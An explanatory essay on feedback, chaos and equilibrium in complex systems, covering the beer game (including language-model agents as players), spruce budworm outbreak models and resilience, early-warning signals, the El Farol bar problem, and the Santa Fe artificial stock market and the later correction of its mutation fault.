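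Other system dynamicists doubted that chaos in their models was important. Saeed and Bach (1990), in *Is Deterministic Chaos Only a Property of Models?*, examined models of migration, of a firm's resources and of long economic waves. In each, the chaos came from unrealistic equations, settings or inputs, and small corrections removed it. Richardson describes a similar case, a simple model with a delayed balancing loop. As its settings changed, its behaviour went from fading waves to permanent ones and then to chaos. The complex behaviour disappeared when someone corrected a subtle error.

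The beer game is less open to this objection, because a ban on negative orders is realistic. *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model* (1999) supports the same conclusion, since it also reports chaos at realistic settings. In a related experiment on capital investment, Sterman (1988), in *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System*, found that most of the fitted rules returned to equilibrium when simulated, while about 40 per cent gave cycles or chaos. The result differed from player to player.

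### Language-model players

Recent experiments have used language models as the players. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of the same model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. The best arrangement used Qwen-3 4B, a small model from 2025, with a limit on spending and with current customer demand visible to every agent. Its costs were 80 per cent lower than the students'.

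Long and colleagues ran each 25-week game 30 times with the same demand and instructions, and costs varied widely between runs. Without extra help, Qwen-3 4B had an average cost of 1,585, but its worst run cost 2,847. For GPT-5 mini, the average was 3,927 and the worst run cost 8,644. Orders differed little between runs at the retailer and much more at the factory, and the differences generally grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, after the "bullwhip effect", in which swings in orders grow towards the factory. Small differences also grow in chaotic systems, but the experiment does not establish chaos because the models also make new random choices every week.

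A common way to reduce random errors is to ask a model the same question many times and take the majority answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the variation remained. They conclude that the models lack a sound ordering policy, and they report two familiar mistakes, overreacting to backlogs and neglecting goods on order. The feedback loop probably also contributes to the variation. Demand was the same in every run, so voting must have left some differences between early orders, which the delays could then enlarge.

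Two other remedies worked better. Further training that rewarded the agents for low costs across the whole chain improved reliability the most. Giving each agent a fixed budget was simpler, and reduced total costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. The budget limits the size of an agent's mistakes, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgement. Whoever sets the budget can rely on that limit without predicting what the agent will order.

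A player's results also depend on its partners. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests, has a language model play the beer game with partners that follow a fixed equation. They order the current demand plus corrections for low inventory and backlog, but don't account for goods already on order, which is the mistake Sterman found in people. Demand jumps from 100 to 400 units, and even a model with a perfect ordering rule would face swings created by its partners, so its score measures how well it copes with that particular chain.

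### The Limits to Growth

The best-known system dynamics study concerned the whole world. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a model of population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. In its "standard run", which continued historical patterns without major changes in policy, population and industry grew beyond what the remaining resources could support and declined before 2100. The book recommends "global equilibrium" as a goal, with population and capital held roughly constant by deliberate policy. The model reached this equilibrium when the simulated policies began in 1975, but could not sustain it when they began in 2000. It is therefore hard to read the study as assuming that the world returns to equilibrium by itself.

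### Structure fixed in advance

A better objection is that the modeller decides beforehand which stocks exist and what affects them. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* argued that it gave too small a role to new technology and to prices, which can lead people to replace scarce resources with more plentiful ones. Marmorstein (2022), in *Fools! Stop Mysticizing System Dynamics*, makes a related complaint about models of software teams. He argues that almost anything can appear in a diagram as a stock, but the diagram then shows only how it accumulates. In one such diagram, faster releases help only if finished code is waiting in a queue. But a programmer who can release a change in a minute instead of an hour can also learn quickly how the live system behaves, which is valuable even though nothing accumulates.

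Sterman writes in *Testing Behavioral Simulation Models by Direct Experiment* that a model should represent a system's structure and decision rules "with enough accuracy for the purpose at hand". The beer game does well by this standard, because its delays and costs are fixed and its purpose is to explain a few months of ordering. Even in this game, though, players may not keep to one rule. Kunze and Gündüz (2006) ran further games and suggested that policies that change over time could explain the players' decisions. Sterman left the question of how players revise their rules to later research.

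A modeller can add such changes. Lomi, Larsen and Ginsberg (1997) simulated adaptive learning in a system dynamics model and obtained complex behaviour, including chaos in extreme cases. But the modeller still has to specify in advance how the learning works and what it can alter, just as Ashby built every possible wiring into the homeostat's switches. The reply therefore covers a manager who gradually starts to count the supply line, but not one who opens a second brewery, or traders who invent rules that no one put into the model.

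## The spruce budworm: a forest that persists by fluctuating

Players in the beer game watched their inventories and made them swing. Foresters in eastern Canada watched the foliage on their trees and had more success keeping it green, but this also helped to keep an insect outbreak going for over twenty years.

The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of balsam fir and spruce. For decades at a time it is so rare that surveys barely detect it, and then its numbers can grow a thousandfold in three or four years. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979) describes outbreaks that spread over thousands of square kilometres and collapse after 7 to 16 years, often after killing much of the forest. Tree rings from eastern North America record outbreaks as far back as 1704, typically 30 to 45 years apart.

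By the early 1950s, much of New Brunswick's forest was mature and an outbreak had begun. The province started to spray insecticide intensively, and the trees kept enough foliage to survive and to supply the timber industry. But the budworm didn't become rare again. A moderate infestation persisted, with smaller and faster swings than in a natural outbreak, and in the early 1970s it spread across the whole region. The forest was still mature and green, so it could feed a full outbreak whenever spraying faltered. Clark and colleagues list several ways spraying could falter, including resistance to the insecticide, errors in mixing or delivering it, and legal limits on its use.

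The effects may have reached beyond the province. Newfoundland, an island with worse weather for budworm, had previously had only brief, sparse outbreaks. Clark and Holling (1979), in *Process Models, Equilibrium Structures, and Population Dynamics*, report that unusual numbers of egg-carrying moths arrived there from the mainland and a moderately serious outbreak followed in the early 1970s.

New Brunswick could not be observed both with and without spraying, so the claim that spraying prolonged the outbreak rests on the record of earlier outbreaks and on models of what the forest would have done unsprayed.

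### Stability and resilience

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling drew a general distinction between stability and resilience from this case. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) defines stability as a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb disturbance and keep the same relationships between its populations.

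By these definitions the budworm forest has low stability and high resilience. Between outbreaks, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. During an outbreak, budworm kills mostly fir, which makes room for the other trees. Dense young fir and spruce then replace the dead stands. The outbreaks therefore help keep all three kinds of tree in the forest, and the new fir feeds later generations of budworm.

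Holling renamed the two ideas in a 1996 essay, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to an equilibrium. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before different processes take over and its structure changes.

Judging whether the forest has persisted still requires deciding which relationships count, and over what area. A stand of fir that budworm has killed has not persisted in any useful sense, even if the regional mixture of fir, spruce and birch has. A sawmill owner with rights to that stand could accept Holling's account of resilience and still want the stand sprayed.

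### A model with three equilibria

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, reduced the budworm's side of the story to one equation. In scaled form it is

rate of change of u = r × u × (1 − u/q) − u²/(1 + u²).

Here u is the number of larvae per branch, in units of the density at which predators eat at half their maximum rate. The first term is logistic growth up to a limit q set by food. Unlike May's rule, which jumps from one season to the next, this growth is continuous and can't overshoot the limit by itself. The second term is predation, mainly by birds. Predation is very small when budworm is rare, because birds look for other food, and rises steeply as they learn to search for budworm. It levels off at 1 because each bird can eat only so much and the number of birds is limited.

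At an equilibrium, growth and predation are equal. One such equilibrium is u = 0, but it is unstable because a few larvae are enough to start growth. To find the others we can divide both terms by u, which gives r(1 − u/q) = u/(1 + u²). For r = 0.5 and q = 10 this becomes

u³ − 10u² + 21u − 10 = (u − 2)(u² − 8u + 5) = 0,

with solutions of about 0.68, 2 and 7.32.

At u = 1, growth adds 0.45 and birds remove 0.50, so the population falls towards 0.68. At u = 3, growth adds 1.05 and birds remove 0.90, so the population rises towards 7.32. The low and high equilibria are therefore stable, and the one at 2 is an unstable threshold between them. Birds limit the population at the low equilibrium and food limits it at the high one.

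The number r compares how fast budworm can multiply with how much the predators can eat. It rises as the forest grows, because the same birds have more branches to search. In the table, q stays at 10 and only r changes. The last column gives the time, in the model's units, for a small disturbance at the low equilibrium to shrink by half.

| r | Low equilibrium | Threshold | Outbreak equilibrium | Time to halve |
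| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | none | none | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 5.84 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 7.32 | 3.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 7.67 | 8.0 |
| 0.60 | none | none | 7.93 | none |

At about r = 0.56 the low equilibrium meets the threshold and both disappear. Any budworm population, however small, then grows into an outbreak. An outbreak can also start earlier if moths arrive from elsewhere or a run of warm, dry years helps larvae survive. At r = 0.40 the population would have to grow eightfold to cross the threshold, but at 0.55 it has to grow by only half.

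The table also shows why Holling needed separate terms for engineering and ecological resilience. As r rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the population recovers slightly faster, so engineering resilience increases. But ecological resilience falls, because at 0.30 the population returns to the low equilibrium after any disturbance, while at 0.40 a large enough disturbance sends it to an outbreak.

### Fast and slow variables

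Budworm numbers can change greatly within months, but a tree needs 7 to 10 years to replace its foliage and may live for more than a century. Ludwig and colleagues therefore treat budworm as a fast variable and the forest as a slow one. They first hold the forest fixed and find where budworm numbers settle, then let the forest change while budworm numbers adjust to it.

Suppose r rises slowly from 0.40 with budworm at the low equilibrium. The population grows from 0.46 to 1.14, then jumps to 7.72 at r = 0.56. The caterpillars strip the trees, and r starts to fall. When r is back at 0.50, the population is 7.32, whereas it was 0.68 at the same branch area on the way up. The birds can't regain control because there are far more larvae than they can eat. The high equilibrium persists until r falls to about 0.38, where it meets the threshold and disappears, and the population drops from 4.78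 to 0.44.

Setting q = 10 keeps the arithmetic easy, but Ludwig and colleagues estimate q at about 300. At that value, the budworm population jumps up at r = 0.50 and down at about r = 0.013. On their fitted values, an outbreak becomes unavoidable once the forest has about half its maximum branch area, and the high equilibrium disappears only when slightly more than 1 per cent of that maximum is left, though the trees may die before then. The equations cover only one outbreak and must be restarted with young trees to model the next.

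The same model explains how spraying could produce a permanent outbreak. Let e be the trees' energy reserve as a fraction of its maximum. During a full outbreak, e changes in proportion to

e(1 − e) − M,

where M compares how fast the larvae consume energy with how fast the trees can produce it. As with the logistic rule, the product e(1 − e) is never more than 1/4. If M is greater than 1/4, the trees must decline. The field data give M = 0.71, so an unsprayed outbreak destroys the forest and then itself. But if spraying keeps the larvae to about a third of their outbreak density, consumption falls below the critical level. The trees can then survive and go on feeding the larvae, and insects, branches and energy reserves can all stay high. Ludwig and colleagues identify this equilibrium with the "perpetual outbreak" in New Brunswick.

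The sprayed forest is in equilibrium only together with the sprayers, much as the homeostat's wiring was stable only with the glass fibre attached. If the spraying stops, the full outbreak resumes.

### What this implies for control

A manager who counted only insects would see little to worry about as r rose from 0.40 to 0.55, because budworm would double but remain rare compared with an outbreak. Meanwhile, the threshold would fall from 3.69 to 1.40. Holding a visible fast variable steady does not stop a slow one from moving towards the point where control fails. Spraying made this problem worse by preserving the mature trees that kept r high.

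Holling saw the same danger wherever managers try to take a constant yield from nature. Fishing boats on Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the fish had almost disappeared. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that was still scarce in the lake. Holling argues that decades of heavy fishing had left the trout unable to withstand even a small extra loss, although this was not obvious from the catch. The lake's chemistry and its other fish were also changing, so the example illustrates his argument but does not prove it.

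Control does not always backfire. Clark and colleagues tried other policies in a detailed simulation of the province. They began with spraying and harvesting rules suggested by a mathematical optimisation, which meant spraying about 25 per cent of the area a year. Adding a rule to cut older trees before the forest reached the critical branch density reduced this to 2 per cent, once the initial outbreak was under control. However, the forest shrank, and unemployment became high and erratic.

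Their other proposal was to act while budworm was still rare. They assumed that a virus, or more birds, could kill an additional 25 per cent of the older larvae, and only where the insects were few and the trees were approaching the critical density. In the simulation, this raised the critical density by a third and nearly eliminated later spraying, without job losses. The policy would suppress fluctuations at least as thoroughly as the original spraying programme. Because it works by raising the critical density, whether it would work in a real forest depends on whether such a threshold exists there.

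### Is the model right?

The detailed simulation passed some demanding tests. When Clark and colleagues changed only the weather and the share of vulnerable trees to match north-western Ontario, outbreaks became more severe and came about 60 years apart, as they do there. With Newfoundland's conditions, the simulation produced no outbreaks. When Clark and Holling then added moths arriving over two years, a single moderate outbreak followed.

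The test on New Brunswick itself was less clear. Clark and colleagues call the agreement between the simulation and the sprayed province "striking". Clark and Holling, who used a version with a larger map, say the predicted and observed maps clearly don't match. The real outbreak stalled in the centre of the province and reached the north only in the late 1960s, while the simulated one quickly spread everywhere. Province-wide averages agreed better. The mismatch might come from a wrong rule in the model or from small errors in the starting conditions that grew over time, and the survey data were not enough to determine which.

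The entomologist Tomoo Royama posed the deeper challenge in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm* (1984), where he reanalysed the field data from New Brunswick and rejected the idea of separate low and high equilibria. He argued that budworm numbers follow one slow oscillation with a period of about 35 years, driven by parasites, an unexplained cause of death among the larvae and probably disease. Their effect lags behind the number of budworm, and this delay produces the oscillation, as in the beer game. In his account, predation, food shortage and weather do not cause the basic cycle, and arriving moths add smaller fluctuations but do not set off an outbreak.

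Both accounts predict decades of rarity followed by a few years of abundance, so a record of outbreak dates can't show which is right. They differ in what they predict when moths arrive in a forest where budworm is still rare. If there is a threshold, a large enough influx should start an outbreak early. If Royama is right, the influx should only move the population temporarily away from its cycle. The accounts also differ on the role of birds, which Clark and Holling proposed to test by removing predators from isolated stands of moderate density where budworm was scarce. If there were no signs of an outbreak within three generations, they wrote, "we'll need a new theory".

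Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues (2016) reviewed the dispute in *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm Population Ecology*. Intensive studies of the 1980s outbreak supported Royama's main point, that natural enemies drive the oscillation, but suggested that the condition of the trees matters more than he had proposed. Studies of sparse populations revived the idea of something like a threshold. When budworm is very rare, moths have trouble finding mates and natural enemies kill a larger share of the larvae. Immigration may help a population overcome both problems. Pureswaran and colleagues found support for parts of each account and called for more research on low densities, where the accounts differ most.

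New Brunswick has since tried acting early. From 2014 to 2018, a consortium sprayed places where budworm was still scarce but increasing. *Positive Results of an Early Intervention Strategy to Suppress a Spruce Budworm Outbreak* (MacLean et al., 2019) reports that after treatments covering more than 420,000 hectares, larvae were considerably scarcer in northern New Brunswick than in neighbouring Quebec. This is encouraging for the threshold account, but five years is a short part of a 35-year cycle, and the paper acknowledges that the decline might be temporary.

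The simple model therefore looks incomplete as an account of budworm. The argument about slow variables doesn't depend entirely on it, since any system with a slowly moving threshold will have the same problem. That doesn't establish how common such systems are.

### Warning signs

Slower recovery from small disturbances may be a sign that a system is approaching a threshold. In the model, the time to halve a disturbance rises from 3.4 at r = 0.50 to 8.0 at 0.55 and about 35 at 0.559. Close to the critical value, growth and predation almost cancel over a range of densities, so a displaced population returns slowly. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) argued that many different systems should behave this way. Where nobody can apply a test disturbance, the sign to look for is a change in random fluctuations, which should become larger and last longer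 because each shock is still fading when the next one arrives.

These signs have given warning in experiments. Dai and colleagues (2012) diluted yeast populations more and more heavily and saw larger and slower fluctuations before the populations collapsed. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory bass to a lake and detected warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Pace and colleagues (2017) added nutrients to a lake until the signs of an algal bloom appeared, then stopped, and the bloom subsided.

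In each case, the researchers knew which threshold they were approaching and measured the right quantity often. Results from ordinary monitoring are weaker. Burthe and colleagues (2016) tested the indicators on many long ecological records and found that they did not consistently predict abrupt changes. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out that studies of known collapses are biased. Some systems collapse through a run of bad luck, without having moved closer to a threshold, and such a run can look like slowing recovery. Studying only collapses therefore makes the indicators seem more reliable than they are.

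This method would be hard to apply to budworm. The relevant disturbances happen when the insect is rare, and Clark and colleagues regard accurate sampling at such densities as impractical. Recovery also speeds up at first as r rises and slows noticeably only near the end, as the last column of the table shows. And slow recovery would give no warning of an influx of moths that carried the population over the threshold in one season. Measuring the age and branch area of the trees is easier and more direct, provided the forester already suspects they matter.

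### The balance of nature

The budworm dispute is part of a much older argument over whether nature returns to a balance. The ecologists Charles Elton and Robert MacArthur held that communities with many links between species should be steadier, because food and energy can take another route when one species becomes rare. May's mathematical work showed that this isn't true in general, since complex systems assembled at random are usually less stable than simple ones. Ashby's work with random arrays had suggested the same. May also pointed out that evolution has probably produced only a small subset of all possible ecosystems, so MacArthur's conclusion might still hold in nature. Holling adds that a community with more species might fluctuate more and still be more likely to persist.

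Replacing a single equilibrium with several was not an obvious step. Connell and Sousa (1983), in *On the Evidence Needed to Judge Ecological Stability or Persistence*, found no convincing case of multiple stable states in natural communities that people had not exploited. They preferred to describe communities as persisting within bounds that allow for chance, which is close to the idea of a bounded set. Their restriction to unexploited communities excludes examples such as the lake trout. Later experiments, many in laboratories, have found alternative stable states in some systems but not in others.

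The budworm model rejects the idea of a single balance but keeps much of the older way of thinking. For a given forest it has one or two stable equilibria, and the slow growth and death of trees move the insect population between them. When the detailed simulation includes new trees, it produces repeated outbreaks about 30 to 40 years apart. It can't predict the year of the next outbreak, because weather and migrating moths affect the timing, but a forester could use it to judge whether the trees would support one. The model's rules and list of variables never change, so it can't show the insects evolving resistance to insecticide, one of the dangers that Clark and colleagues warned about.

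## The Santa Fe stock market: traders who keep changing their rules

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studied systems whose parts change their own rules, unlike the insects in the budworm model. With colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, he helped build an artificial stock market in which traders revise their forecasting rules. Whether the market settled seemed to depend on how often they did so.

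### Perpetual novelty

Holland's agents consist of if-then rules. The "if" part lists conditions, and the "then" part is an action or a signal that may trigger other rules. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) describes two problems that such an agent has to solve to improve.

One task is to work out which rules deserve credit for a success. A chess player learns who won, but not which early move made the win possible. Holland gives each rule a numerical strength and runs the rules as a kind of market. When the conditions of several rules are met, those rules bid against each other. Stronger rules can bid more, and the highest bids win. The program subtracts each winning bid from the winner's strength and adds it to the strength of the rules whose signals triggered the winner. A rule therefore gains strength only if it receives more than it gives up. Over many games, the reward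 for winning passes back through the chain of rules to the early moves, without anyone tracing the chain.

The other problem is finding new rules. Random rules almost never work, just as random instructions would almost never improve a computer program. Holland's genetic algorithm instead replaces weak rules with new ones made by recombining parts of strong rules.

Much of each agent's environment consists of other agents, so when one improves, the others' rules may stop working. *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System* quotes Holland's 1995 statement that "perpetual novelty is the hallmark" of complex adaptive systems. He wrote in 2006 that optima and steady states are "at best, short-lived".

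This thesis combines three claims. A system might have an equilibrium that it never reaches. It might have no equilibrium, because new rules break up attractors before they can form. Or equilibrium might be the wrong thing to study, whether or not one exists. Holland makes versions of all three. He writes that agents rarely reach equilibrium and that regular innovation disrupts the formation of attractors. In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, he adds that mathematics based on convergence and fixed points seems to offer few tools for a theory. Testing whether a system reaches a known equilibrium is fairly easy, but showing that it has none is much harder.

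### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur, who worked with Holland at Santa Fe, devised a small example in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to a bar, El Farol, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 go. They know only how many came in past weeks. No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. For example, if they all expect an empty bar, they all go and fill it.

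Arthur gave each simulated person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Every week, each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far.

Attendance went up and down, but its average always converged to 60 because of negative feedback. If 70 people's rules predicted more than 60 for some time, only 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then become the most accurate, and the people who switched to them would start going. On average, 40 people used a rule that predicted more than 60 and the other 60 used a rule that predicted fewer, but the rules in use kept changing. Arthur compares this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go.

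The 40–60 split is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur wanted a simple case in which no forecast is the rational one; he was not trying to solve the game. Kets adds in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that any steady state would require lasting differences between people.

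The people in Arthur's simulation could not invent rules, but Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if evolving rules made a qualitative difference. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) tested this in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*. They gave each simulated person ten formulas for predicting attendance from recent weeks. Before each visit, the program varied the formulas at random for ten generations and kept those that best fitted attendance over the last 12 weeks.

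None of the 300 runs, each of 982 weeks, settled near 60. After the first hundred weeks, average attendance was 56.3, with a standard deviation of 17.6 in a typical run. If each person had gone with a probability of 0.6, the standard deviation would have been about 4.9. People's attempts to predict one another therefore made attendance far more erratic than random choice would have. Evolution may not be the only reason the results differed from Arthur's, because the formulas and the length of memory were also different.

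Fogel and colleagues conclude that such systems shouldn't be expected to converge to an equilibrium, but they could predict how often each attendance figure would occur in the long run. They calculated these frequencies from counts of how often each figure followed each other figure, and the results matched 300 new runs. The bar's owner could therefore have known how many full nights to expect, though not whether the bar would be full in a particular distant week.

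### Building the market

In a stock market, by contrast, people who expect a higher price buy, which raises the price. In standard financial theory, traders share correct expectations, the price reflects all available information, and nobody can profit from patterns in past prices except by luck. Many traders believe they can, and trading on such patterns is known as technical trading. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) tests which view holds in a simulated market of traders who learn.

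Arthur and colleagues began with an objection to the standard theory. If all traders make the same forecasts and know it, they can calculate the price from expected future dividends. If their forecasts may differ, each trader has to forecast what the others will forecast, which depends on what they expect everyone else to forecast, and so on without end. Arthur and colleagues argue that even perfectly intelligent traders can't deduce the right forecast then, so they have to try out hypotheses and keep those that work.

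The artificial market has 25 traders, who divide their money between a bond that pays a fixed rate of interest and a stock that pays a varying dividend. In each period, the dividend keeps 95 per cent of its previous deviation from its mean, and a random shock changes it further. The traders don't know that the dividend follows this process.

Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, whose conditions refer to 12 yes-or-no facts about the market. Six of these facts compare the price with the dividend. Four are technical, and show whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The last two are controls that carry no information, since one is always true and the other always false. For each fact, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore it. The rule forecasts the next price plus dividend as a × (current price + dividend) + b, with its own values of a and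 b. For example, a rule might apply only when the price is above its five-period average, and forecast that the next price plus dividend will be 96 per cent of the present total.

A period has four steps.

1. The program announces the dividend.
2. Each trader finds the rules whose conditions are met and combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones.
3. Each trader's demand for shares is (forecast − (1 + r) × price) / (λ × variance). Here r is the interest rate, λ is the trader's aversion to risk, and the variance measures how uncertain the forecast is.
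4. The program finds the price at which total demand equals the 25 shares in existence. When the next price and dividend are known, it updates the accuracy of the rules that applied.

Every so often, the genetic algorithm also replaces some of each trader's poor rules with new ones.

Suppose that interest is 10 per cent, λ × variance is 2 and the dividend is 10. If every trader forecasts a total of 90, the price is 80, because each trader then wants (90 − 88)/2 = 1 share. If 12 traders instead forecast 92 and 12 forecast 88, the price is still 80, but the optimists want two shares each and the pessimists want none. Disagreement can therefore produce a lot of trading without moving the price.

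With the same numbers, a mistaken forecast is much more accurate when every trader shares it. If one trader forecasts 100 and the rest stay at 90, the price rises only to 80.4. The next total will be about 90.4 if the dividend and forecasts stay the same, so that trader is wrong by almost 10. If all 25 forecast 100, the price rises to 89.1 and the total to 99.1, so they are wrong by only about 0.9. If they then forecast 99.1, the total's gap above 90 shrinks by another eleventh. Repeating this pulls the shared mistake back towards equilibrium, but only slowly.

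In the standard equilibrium, every trader uses the same forecast, with a = 0.95 and b = 4.5 in this example. The price depends only on the dividend, so their sum drifts back towards its mean at the same rate as the dividend, and the best forecast needs no conditions.

### Slow and fast revision

Arthur and colleagues compared a market in which the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average with one in which it ran every 250. They changed two other learning settings, but report that changing only the frequency gives materially the same results. They ran each market 25 times for 250,000 periods. The table shows the medians.

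|  | Revision every 1,000 periods | Revision every 250 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.1002 | 2.1007 |
| Excess kurtosis of returns | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common.

When the traders revised their rules slowly, the price quickly approached the standard equilibrium. The traders became alike, traded little and stopped using the technical conditions. New rules still caused some noise.

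When the traders revised their rules faster, the price looked much the same at first sight, though it was a little lower because the traders disliked the extra uncertainty. But the gap between the price and its equilibrium level sometimes grew and then collapsed, which Arthur and colleagues describe as temporary bubbles and crashes. Large price changes came in bursts, as they do in real markets. The number of technical conditions in the traders' rules levelled off by about period 150,000 and showed no sign of falling in informal runs of a million periods.

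Arthur and colleagues explain technical trading by mutual reinforcement. If several traders happen to have rules that predict a further rise after a rise, their buying pushes the price up and makes the rules look accurate. They suggest that the bursts occur because a successful new forecast changes the market, which leads other traders to switch rules and change the market again. The bursts became more pronounced when they made traders update their estimates of each rule's accuracy faster, and so switch sooner between rules they already had.

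In this faster market, the spread of returns and the number of technical conditions were fairly steady, but the traders' rules kept changing. In some early experiments, Arthur and colleagues froze the rules of successful traders and put these traders back into the market much later. The reintroduced traders did worse than average because the other traders had changed in the meantime.

### A fault in the mutation procedure

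Blake LeBaron, one of the market's designers, recalls in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that the team wanted to build in as little as possible and "let evolution do most of the work". A follow-up paper, *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999), reported that the simulation reproduced several features of real markets. But Ehrentreich (2002) argues in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* that a fault in the program caused some of what had been attributed to evolution.

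The fault was in the step that mutates rules. When this step altered a position in a rule, a position in use had a two-thirds chance of becoming ignored, and an ignored position had a two-thirds chance of coming into use. Because most positions are ignored, mutation added more conditions than it removed. If 5 per cent of positions are in use and the program mutates 1,000 positions, about 33 of the 50 conditions in use disappear and about 633 new ones appear. Mutation alone would push the share of positions in use towards one-half.

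The market slightly penalized rules for every condition they used, which kept the actual share far lower. But faster revision means more mutation, so it would raise the number of technical conditions even if they were useless. Ehrentreich adds that a condition can belong to a rule that no trader acts on. Comparing technical conditions with the two controls is therefore more informative than comparing slow and fast markets, because the fault adds to both kinds of condition alike.

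Ehrentreich wrote a version in which mutation was neutral, and added a check to remove contradictory conditions. Technical trading did not appear at any speed of revision, even temporarily. In the long run the traders stopped using conditions altogether, including those that compared price with dividend, which was the right response to random dividends. The traders were able to learn conditions. When Ehrentreich gave them dividends that alternated in a regular pattern, they used some conditions extensively and earned more than traders who had none available.

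The next table compares his corrected market with LeBaron and colleagues' figures for the original. The fourth column gives the share of runs in which a statistical test detected bursts of volatility, and the last column uses a different scale from the one in the earlier table.

| Revision every | Version | Excess kurtosis | Runs with bursts | Trading volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 periods | original | 0.072 | 44% | 0.355 |
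| 1,000 periods | corrected | 0.004 | 20% | 0.244 |
| 250 periods | original | 0.320 | 100% | 0.706 |
| 250 periods | corrected | 0.001 | 40% | 0.271 |
| 20 periods | corrected | 0.050 | 48% | 0.876 |
| 1 period | corrected | 9.046 | 100% | 1.359 |

When traders revise their rules every 250 periods, the corrected market is close to the standard equilibrium. Prices become volatile again only when traders revise much faster, and the volatility is unmistakable when they revise in every period. Ehrentreich therefore still accepts that the speed of learning separates two kinds of market, but the boundary is at a much faster speed than in the original model, and the two kinds do not differ in technical trading. In *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (2004), he again found that traders always learn to ignore the conditions in their rules.

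The remaining difference probably arises because a trader needs time to judge a rule. In these runs, the estimate of a rule's accuracy depended mainly on about the last 75 periods. A trader who revises every 250 periods can therefore test a rule fairly well before deciding whether to keep it, while one who replaces the 20 worst of 100 rules every period is mostly reacting to chance. The effect of revising then depends on how fast traders revise compared with how fast they can measure the results. Ehrentreich's later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, makes the related point that unfit trading rules can survive when selection is weak.

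In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi, Parker and Bedau found that each trader in the original market earned more by using technical rules whatever the others did, although all would have earned more if nobody had used them. In the corrected market, Ehrentreich found that technical rules gave only a slight advantage, which lasted until prices had come close to equilibrium.

Arthur and colleagues claimed that their complex regime was robust to changes in the settings and in how traders learned, but this now looks wrong for technical trading. The evidence for complicated prices is stronger because it doesn't come from this program alone. Arthur and colleagues cite a simpler model by William Brock and Cars Hommes, in which a few types of trader adapt their beliefs and the price behaves in similarly varied ways.

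### When learning finds the equilibrium

The corrected market offered good conditions for learning the standard solution. The dividends followed one formula throughout, and the traders' rules were able to express the right forecast. When most traders were nearly right, the price punished the few who were not. Traders also had many thousands of periods in which to find this out. Lawrence Blume and David Easley had proved in 1982, for a simpler model, that evolution among traders can make this kind of equilibrium stable. (Theorems on learning in games give conditions of their own.)

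The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent had expected this result and told Arthur and Holland that agents of Holland's type would quickly learn the standard solution. They and Ellen McGrattan had already tried such agents in a model of trade without money. The agents came to use the good that was cheapest to store as their medium of exchange, as standard theory predicted.

Arthur accepts that learning can end in equilibrium. In his bar paper, he writes that sometimes only one set of beliefs is consistent with the results it produces, and people are drawn to it. More often, he thinks, there are many such sets, and an economy may move between them or get stuck in one for a while. Arthur had headed the Santa Fe Institute's economics programme from its start in 1988. In *Complexity Economics*, Arthur (2013) recalls that it had no clear plans at the time. Complexity economics, which grew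 out of the programme, studies how people revise their behaviour in response to results they have jointly produced, and leaves open whether that process ends in equilibrium.

Comparing a market with an equilibrium can make the market easier to understand, even if it never settles. Arthur and colleagues tested their program by making every trader use the equilibrium forecast and checking that the forecast came true. They also measured bubbles as departures from the equilibrium price. Without that price, it would have been hard to tell whether there was a bubble or how large it was.

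This counts against the stronger parts of Holland's thesis, at least for this market. The market had an equilibrium, which was useful to know, and traders came close to it when they revised their rules slowly but not when they revised them fast enough. A system with no equilibrium at all would need open-ended change, and Holland wrote in 2006 that no computer model had yet shown open-ended evolution. Traders in the Santa Fe market can combine the 12 facts in more than half a million ways, but they can't take account of a thirteenth or issue a new kind of security.

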